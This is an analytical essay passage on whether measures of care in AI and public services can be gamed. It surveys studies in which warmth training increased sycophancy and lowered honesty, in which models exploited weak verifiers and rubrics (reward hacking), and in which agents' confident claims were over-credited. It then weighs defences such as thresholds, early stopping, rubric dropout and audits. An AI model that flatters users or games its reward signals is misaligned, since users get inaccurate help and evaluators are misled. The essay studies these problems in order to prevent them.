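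The last measure, exit readiness, involves rehearsing the system's shutdown. Civic AI recommends two drills a year to check that records transfer properly and that the service continues. A city could hold its drills on quiet Sundays with a few hundred tidy files and pass every time. Meanwhile, the caseworkers who once handled claims by hand may have retired or forgotten how. In a real shutdown, the files would reach the housing office, but nobody there would know what to do with a case like Elena's.

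The closest thing to a real trial is Taiwan's campaign against fraudulent advertisements. In a speech, Tang (2026) reported that 447 citizens discussed how to respond, and that 85 per cent endorsed the main package while the rest could accept it. Within a year, scam advertisements impersonating real people fell by 94 per cent. Tang credits this to giving people a voice. But Taiwan also passed a law that made platforms jointly liable for such advertisements, so it is unclear from the fall alone how much the discussion contributed beyond making the law possible.

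Civic AI adds that, according to a Reuters investigation, Meta redirected the advertisements to nearby places without such a law. People there were affected too, but a count of scam advertisements in Taiwan would leave them out. Civic AI also acknowledges that Taiwan is a favourable case and that the framework "still needs testing in harder soil".

### Training models to be warm

There is more experimental evidence about warmth, a quality that people associate with care. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to give warmer answers. They took real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style, and trained the models to imitate the result. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025),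 includes the rewriting instructions, which were to show empathy, reassure users and validate their feelings while preserving every fact.

The researchers scored warmth by how closely an answer resembled the way people talk to a friend or mentor rather than a stranger or an examiner. The scores rose steeply over two passes through the training data and then levelled off. Human raters also found the trained models warmer. But error rates rose on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30.

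The damage was greatest where a caring answer would matter most. The difference between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad and 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. Ibrahim and colleagues had expected something like this, because people who want to seem kind often soften bad news or avoid contradicting someone, and a model that learns to write like them may learn to do the same. Four of the five models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge, and all five did on mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could have missed the problem.

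To test whether warmth or further training in general had done the damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of their models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models stayed about as accurate as the originals or became more accurate. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but length explained little of the difference, which was still 7 points after adjusting for it. Instructing models to be warm, without further training, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

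In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argued that to isolate the effect of warmth, researchers must compare warm models with models trained on the same conversations in their original tone. They trained each of three models twice on almost 16,000 conversations, once with the replies rewritten to be warmer and once with the original replies. Training on the original replies also made the models worse. On a test of common falsehoods, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 74 to 65 per cent with either version. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on general knowledge fell from 49 to 35 per cent with the original replies, but only to 44 per cent with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues concluded that the main problem is a mismatch between casual conversations and the factual questions in the tests.

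Model size may explain part of the disagreement. The cold comparison used models with at least 32 billion parameters, whereas at least two of Shi and colleagues' three models had only 8 billion. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model was the only one whose score fell on MMLU, a standard test of broad knowledge and reasoning. This suggests that small models may lose more from any further training.

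Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set from material that resembled the tests. One version made every answer warm. The other varied the tone, so that answers were direct for mathematics, firm when a user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. With this training set, constant warmth did little harm to most factual scores. It still lowered the models' scores on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as its belief:

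| Model | Honesty before training | Always warm | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The test has only 125 questions, so Qwen3-8B's drop could be partly chance, and the varied training set differed in more than warmth. But all three models were least honest when trained to be warm all the time. The results support Shi and colleagues' claim that earlier researchers blamed warmth for some damage it didn't cause, but they don't show that constant warmth is harmless. They suggest that a model can be warm when someone needs comfort without being warm about everything, which is closer to how good carers behave.

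A measure of empathy would not have revealed these problems. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the warm conversations, the average score GPT-4o gave its counselling answers rose from 3.47 to 4.28, while the model's accuracy on common falsehoods fell. Warmth may not have caused that fall, but someone who watched only the counselling score would have thought the model was improving.

None of this tests the 6-Pack directly. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth by the impression an answer gives, whereas most of Tang and Green's measures concern what an organisation does. Trust-under-loss is the measure most exposed to the same problem, because a warm apology might raise it even when the recipient gets nothing else.

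### Whether a relationship can be gamed

A defender of care could reply that a warm tone was never care. In their July 2026 essay *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’*, Green, Macaskill and Steffeney write that care is a relationship made up of trust, presence and "small, often unseen acts of recognition", and conclude that no technology can replicate it. One might go further and argue that care cannot be gamed, because someone who sits with a patient only to improve a statistic isn't really caring.

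This argument is correct about care, but it doesn't apply to measures of care. Nobody can game being healthy either, yet hospitals can game their records of patients' health. Suppose a care home counts evening visits by volunteers. One volunteer spends an hour with a lonely resident, which counts as one visit, and another looks in on twelve residents for five minutes each, which counts as twelve. If the home rewards volunteers by the number of visits, it will get more short ones. It will also have a reason to discourage the first volunteer's relationship with the resident, even though that relationship is as real as ever.

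If care consists largely of acts that nobody else sees, it should be harder to measure than most goals, because records can cover only the care that leaves evidence. An ambulance's arrival is a definite event that can be timed, but a crew's kindness to a frightened man may leave no trace except in his memory.

The relational view has one real advantage, which is that a person receiving care can say that it isn't working, and may know things that no auditor could find out. Tronto includes responsiveness among her phases because competent, well-meaning carers can still get it wrong. A software test, by contrast, stays the same however badly the program serves its users. But once someone turns the person's answer into a score, it becomes a proxy with the weaknesses of any other measure of approval.

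Even genuine care isn't always good. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), the philosopher B. Scot Rousse points out that drug cartels care about their operations. He argues that ethical care must also respect people's autonomy and remain answerable to others. An assistant devoted to one tenant might help her mislead her neighbours, so even a perfect measure of its devotion to her wouldn't show whether its care was ethical.

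Companion chatbots show how much the appearance of a relationship can differ from a real one. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) cites an analysis of 35,390 excerpts from conversations with companion systems, which identified six kinds of harmful behaviour, including the facilitation of self-harm. It also cites Muldoon and Parke's term "cruel companionship" for products that promise intimacy but cannot return it. Someone who feels that a chatbot cares may well sincerely give it high marks for care.

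Tang and Green agree that AI can imitate the outward signs of care without the substance. Civic AI therefore doesn't require a system to feel or simulate care. In a flood, the AI would track where the water is rising and who needs to leave, and neighbours would provide the comfort. Tang and Green argue that one-to-one chatbots are under pressure to flatter, whereas the same model in a group chat has to help people reconcile their wishes. That is plausible for a family planning a holiday, but Tang and Green give no experimental evidence for it, and a model in a group could still flatter whoever decides whether to keep using it.

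### Helping people to need less help

Christian takes a more favourable view of how close AI methods have come to care. He describes three stages. At first, researchers wrote a reward and the machine pursued it. Later methods let a machine watch people and infer what they were trying to do, much as a toddler will open a door for an adult whose hands are full. Learning from preferences then let researchers teach machines things that people can recognise but can't define or demonstrate. In Christian's account, this method produces the response that a focus group would approve of.

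At each stage the machine takes more account of what people want, which is part of caring. But Christian argues that a good carer sometimes refuses. A parent stops a child from putting metal into an electrical socket, and a system that served a compulsive gambler's apparent wishes would worsen the addiction. Christian considers several grounds for refusing, including the carer's own values, what the person's future self would want, the person's higher aims, and some objective idea of wellbeing, but he doesn't settle on one. Without an agreed ground, evaluators can't tell from a refusal alone whether an assistant was caring or merely unhelpful.

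He also argues that true care helps people to look after one another and, where possible, to stop needing care. This makes ordinary measures of success, such as usage, ambiguous. If an assistant teaches a tenant to read her own lease, she will probably use the assistant less, but she will also use it less if she finds it useless. A company that rewarded frequent use would favour an assistant that kept her dependent.

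According to Rousse's summary of Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, a good caregiver tries to support another person's growing ability to act for themselves rather than produce a predetermined outcome. For example, a parent can want a daughter to be able to choose a career without having chosen one for her. If Gopnik is right, a developer can't fully specify the goal of care in advance, because the person receiving it will help to decide what counts as success. A fixed score could cover some of that person's needs, such as food, safety or accurate information, but not what they will decide to do with their life.

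Rousse suggests judging AI systems by whether they strengthen the skills that people need in order to care. One such skill is putting into words a vague sense that something is wrong. If an assistant asks a tenant what is troubling her instead of writing her complaint for her, the letter may be worse, but she may be better able to write the next one. An evaluator could test this by asking her to write another letter without help, though Rousse doesn't propose a numerical measure.

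### Companies that use the language of care

Green, Macaskill and Steffeney worry instead about who decides what care means. They note that Anthropic's constitution speaks of genuine care for users' wellbeing, and that OpenAI has recommended care work for people whom AI displaces. Other companies sell "digital companions" and "wellbeing assistants". They fear "care-washing", in which companies use such words to make a product seem ethical while keeping people engaged and collecting sensitive data about them. They argue that caring for someone would sometimes mean discouraging them from using the product.

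They don't show that any particular company's concern is insincere, and training a model to consider users' wellbeing may also improve how it behaves. But their objection applies to scores for care as well as claims to care. A high published score would be a more persuasive advertisement than a claim, so a company would have more reason to choose a flattering definition of care. Green helped to design the six measures, so the objection is evidently not to measuring care itself. In a shorter comment, Green calls for minimum standards and independent oversight, with the people who give and receive care at the centre of decisions about how companies build these products.

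Green and colleagues also fear that people will come to expect less from care. If a simulated conversation counts as company, going without human visitors may begin to seem acceptable. They accept that technology can support carers and help them reach more people. But carers, most of them women, already receive too little support, and governments may use AI as a substitute for funding more. A council whose AI care assistant scores well on trust could find it easier to cut the hours of staff who visit people at home.

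## Whether thresholds, audits and changing measures prevent gaming

Tang and Green expect people to try to game their six measures of care, and they propose four main protections. Each community decides what score is good enough, so nobody gains by pushing it higher. The people a system affects write some of its tests. Independent overseers can make the operator pay when it breaks its promises. Users can take their data and leave. Developers who train models on preferences and rules have other protections, such as stopping training early or changing the criteria during training. Researchers have tested several of these in experiments, but most of the evidence on Tang and Green's protections comes from other fields.

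### Good enough instead of as high as possible

A sufficiency threshold is a level of a measure beyond which a higher score earns nothing. It guards against extremal Goodhart, in which the very highest scores go to unusual outputs that the proxy misjudges. The three drafts of the tenant's letter in Gans's example show how well this can work. The good draft has a proxy score of 0.62, the ordinary one 0.48 and the bad one 0.64. Gans doesn't apply a threshold to these drafts, but suppose the assistant keeps drawing from the original model and sends the first draft that scores at least 0.60. It rejects the ordinary drafts and accepts the other two, so the average quality is

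(0.49 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.4) / (0.49 + 0.02) = 0.88

Picking the top scorer from several drafts never did better than 0.844. It always selects the bad draft over the good one, whereas the threshold treats them alike.

| Lowest proxy score accepted | Drafts that pass | Average number of draws | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 1 | 0.743 |
| 0.60 | Good and bad | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.63 | Bad only | 50 | 0.40 |

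A threshold of 0.63 is only slightly stricter than 0.60, but it rejects every good draft. The proxy scores alone don't show which threshold is right, so somebody has to read some of the drafts that pass.

The benefit also depends on how often each draft turns up. Suppose the developer now trains the model, with a reward of 1 for any draft that scores at least 0.60 and 0 for any other. The good and bad drafts earn the same, so the reward gives training no reason to favour the good one. If a share s of the passing drafts are bad, the average quality is

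0.9 × (1 − s) + 0.4 × s = 0.9 − 0.5s

In the original model, s is about 4 per cent. If training makes the bad draft as common as the good one, quality falls to 0.65. Once s passes 31 per cent, the tenant would be better off with a single draft from the original model and no threshold.

In theory a KL penalty prevents this. The policy that best balances the reward against the penalty makes both passing drafts more likely by the same factor, so s stays at 4 per cent. But training may not find that policy. The model can use the same letter calling the rent rise illegal for any tenant, while a good letter depends on the particular tenancy agreement, so it may well learn to write the bad one first. People also look for the easiest way to pass, as the spike at eight minutes in English ambulance response times showed.

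Developers can instead set a threshold for a model's average score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of a method that Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023. In this version, researchers first train a model without a KL penalty and compare its reward-model scores with a gold model's to find the score beyond which quality stops improving. They then train another model to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the original. Training puts more weight on raising the score when it is too low and more on staying close once it is high enough. The drawback is that researchers need a gold model and must deliberately overoptimise one model to set the threshold for the next.

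Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, also recommends thresholds for measuring people and organisations. Salespeople who earn a bonus for reaching a fixed target, for example, have less reason to steal credit from colleagues or pester customers. But people can still game a measure to avoid falling short of a threshold, and a limit can itself become a target. When regulators capped airline crews' working hours and required airlines to log them, the airlines tried to bring those hours as close to the cap as possible, perhaps leaving crews more overworked than before.

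Thresholds can also make people complacent. Manheim describes emissions schemes that rewarded countries for meeting unambitious targets and gave them no reason to do more. A tax on each tonne emitted would have kept rewarding improvement. The 6-Pack has the same weakness if a city can persuade residents to accept a low threshold, because the city then has little reason to reach the people who are hardest to help.

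### Stopping training early

Early stopping limits how far training goes, regardless of the score reached. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop if the developer knows roughly how inaccurate the proxy is.

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. The proxy rises fastest in one direction and the goal in another, and the angle between these directions measures how far the two disagree. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction also advances the goal at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can't continue straight, so training moves it along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lead away from the goal.

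Suppose the developer is confident that the angle between the proxy and the goal is at most θ. If training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it could be moving at an angle of up to φ + θ to the goal's. Once that sum exceeds 90 degrees, the next step might do harm. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, so the developer should stop when

gain in proxy / distance moved < sin θ × g

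where g is the gain per unit of distance when moving straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop when progress falls below half of g. If θ is only 10 degrees, it can continue until progress falls below 17 per cent of g.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in simple simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without the rule, the goal score rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it also lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as the score on any goal within the angle θ might fall, even if the score on the actual goal would have kept rising.

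The guarantee also fails if the developer underestimates θ, and the result can then be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the goal. They found that the rule usually sacrificed less reward when the proxy was more accurate, which is when people need the rule least.

The same idea applies to choosing among finished answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding the point, such as four drafts in the tenant's case, beyond which selecting harder on the proxy starts to do harm.

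### Changing the criteria during training

A model can learn a trick more easily if the trick earns a reward every time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore removed some of a rubric's criteria at random at each training step, always leaving at least three. They scored all the model's answers to a request on the same remaining criteria so the comparison was fair. For evaluation, they used the full rubric.

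Suppose two answers each beat the average by 6 points. One gains all 6 points on a single criterion, and the other gains 1 point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of being removed, both answers lead by 3 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 3 points for the first answer and only 1.2 for the second. The model therefore gets a less reliable signal from a trick that satisfies one criterion than from broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

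They trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, scored the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table gives these scores for the largest model, and the later averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medicine, best score | Medicine, later average | Science, best score | Science, later average |
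|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Across the three model sizes, the largest improvements in the later average were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The smallest model gained nothing in medicine when half the criteria were removed during training. The largest model gained mostly on criteria that required substance. It met 44 per cent of the medical criteria about responding to context when trained with half the criteria removed, compared with 31.3 per cent when trained with all of them.

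Most of the decline remained with dropout. In science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 points with about 30 per cent of criteria removed and 16.4 points with about 50 per cent removed. Stopping at the peak would have worked better, since the model's best science score without dropout was 10 points above the later average of the best dropout run. But finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much, while dropout adds no judging costs.

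Removing too many criteria also does harm. The later medical average was half a point lower with about 60 per cent of the criteria removed than with none removed, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Putting more weight on the criteria that best distinguished the model's answers did worse still, perhaps because those were the ones the model was learning to game.

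Randomly removing criteria protects less against gaming when several of them measure much the same thing. If three such criteria each have an independent 50 per cent chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues got better results by removing similar criteria as a group.

Developers who train on preferences can change the measure by retraining the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that this was most reliable when each round restarted the policy from the original model, which discards any ways of gaming the reward model that the policy has learned. Restarting also leaves less room for improvement, because it discards the policy's genuine progress too.

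### Secret, random and multiple measures

People can't aim at a measure they don't know, so secrecy works against adversarial gaming. Exams depend on this, since pupils know the subject but not the questions. Manheim warns that a measure becomes less secret as people work out what earned them rewards, so a secret measure works best if its designers use it once and then replace it.

In AI training, hiding the rubric may prevent gaming only briefly. The models in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments learned to exploit a weak verifier from its scores, without needing to read the rubric. Keeping a test out of training altogether, or at least hidden from the model, is more effective. Zhong and colleagues hid their software tests this way, although the models then did somewhat worse at their ordinary work.

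Secrecy also conflicts with accountability. Someone who loses her home in a flood and is refused emergency cash should be able to find out which rule decided her claim, and a supplier can't contest a penalty based on a measure it has never seen. It also gives power to the officials who hold the secret. Manheim points out that those officials may be judged on the same results, or that the people they measure may persuade them to cheat.

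Random selection avoids much of this conflict, because an auditor can publish the rules and keep only the choice of cases secret, so staff do not know which files to tidy up. If the auditor draws 400 claims at random from 20,000 and finds that 10 per cent were wrongly decided, the error rate for all 20,000 is probably within 3 percentage points of that.

Manheim also considers choosing the measure after the work is finished. This makes gaming harder but lets officials pick whichever measure supports the decision they wanted. They could limit this by publishing a list of possible measures in advance and letting an outsider choose which ones to use.

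Using several measures helps prevent people from neglecting what a single measure leaves out. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science and art count for nothing, and adding even a crude measure of them reduces the pressure to drop them. But more measures don't help if the same trick raises all of them. Testing pupils in more subjects doesn't reduce cheating in exams, as Manheim observes, and it takes more time away from lessons.

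The 6-Pack reports its six measures separately, so a high score on one can't hide a failure on another. One of its supporting measures, how often the same harm happens again within 90 days, could expose a flood-bot that keeps making small mistakes to win trust by fixing them. But separate thresholds also make a good system more likely to fail by chance. If measurement error gives it a 10 per cent chance of failing each of six independent tests, it will pass all six only 53 per cent of the time.

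### Independent audits and penalties

An audit makes it harder to raise a score by falsifying records if the auditor has information the operator doesn't control. The audit of serious falls in US nursing homes could use hospital bills, which other organisations had written for another purpose. A hospital has no obvious reason to hide falls at a nursing home, though bills also contain errors. Manheim describes how an American insurer might cover treatment for panic disorder but not for generalised anxiety, which tempts clinicians to change the diagnosis.

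A second check is useful to the extent that it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose a false record gets past each of two checks 30 per cent of the time. If the checks fail independently, it gets past both 9 per cent of the time, but if the same trick fools both, the figure remains 30 per cent.

It also helps if the source records what happened rather than somebody's account of it. When an AI agent says that it has booked a flight, a program can look for the booking in the airline's database, whereas a model that reads only the conversation may accept the agent's confident claim. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) used the real outcomes of past attempts to improve the rubric for such a model. On customer-service tasks, the model with the improved rubric passed 11.5 per cent of failed attempts,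 compared with 17.3 per cent for a model with a generic rubric. This is weak evidence for the method, because the difference came from only three attempts and overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

Tang and Green want suppliers to set money aside before launch, to be paid out automatically if they break their promises, and they would give independent overseers a veto. The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how often auditors catch it. Suppose a supplier saves £1,000 by falsifying the record of a claim, and auditors check 5 per cent of claims. If the auditors recognise every false record they check, the supplier escapes 19 times out of 20, so the penalty must exceed £19,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If they recognise only half, it must exceed £39,000.

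Small suppliers and charities may not be able to put up such sums. For smaller community projects, Tang and Green suggest shared insurance and automatic pauses instead. Heavy penalties also give staff more reason to hide mistakes, which was Campbell's worry. Evidence from health services shows more clearly that audits find gaming than that they stop it. In Wiltshire, ambulance staff kept altering response times after inspectors had caught the service doing so.

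A fine affects the company that trained a model, not the model, so it helps prevent gaming only if the company changes what it rewards in training.

### Tests written by the people affected

Letting affected people write tests is the most direct protection against missing criteria. Tang and Green propose a public registry where communities can add and update their own tests. If a system fails a community's test of translation quality, it pauses automatically. A tenant who once missed a deadline to object to a rent rise would probably think to test for deadlines, even if the developer hadn't.

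Manheim recommends that designers imagine how people might game a measure before they introduce it. People affected by the measure could help, because they often know the local shortcuts. But Manheim warns against adding a detailed requirement for every possible trick, which can, for example, leave good teachers no freedom to decide how to spend their time.

Tang and Green argue that suppliers can't "teach to the test" when communities keep changing the tests. That depends on how quickly communities add new ones. If the registry is public, a developer can train on everything in it. A model may then pass last year's translation test while still mistranslating this year's eviction notices. The registry's operators could withhold some tests until after an evaluation, though this would make the registry somewhat less open.

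Writing and updating tests also takes time, and people recovering from a flood have little to spare. The people who have the most time or are best organised may write most of the tests. A rival supplier could submit a misleading test to trigger a pause, so somebody has to decide which tests count. Babies and animals can't write tests, so others would have to write them for them, which brings back the problem of the caregiver who wants the wrong treatment.

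### The right to leave

Tang and Green call exit the ultimate check on people who use a system to push their own agenda. If users can take their data and relationships elsewhere, and communities can copy the software and run it themselves, an operator loses users when it raises its scores in ways that make the service noticeably worse.

The word "noticeably" is the weak point. Users may switch from an assistant that corrects them to one that flatters them, so making it easier to switch could increase the pressure towards sycophancy.

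Making failures public may matter more than threatening to leave. Publicity led hospitals in Wisconsin to work harder even though they lost no patients. Leaving is also a weak protection where there is only one provider. Elena could take her records away from the flood-bot, but if the city is the only source of emergency cash, she has nowhere else to apply. Even a community that is free to copy the software needs money, computers and skilled staff to run it. And when those who have the means to leave do so, the service may lose the complaints that would have improved it for everyone else.
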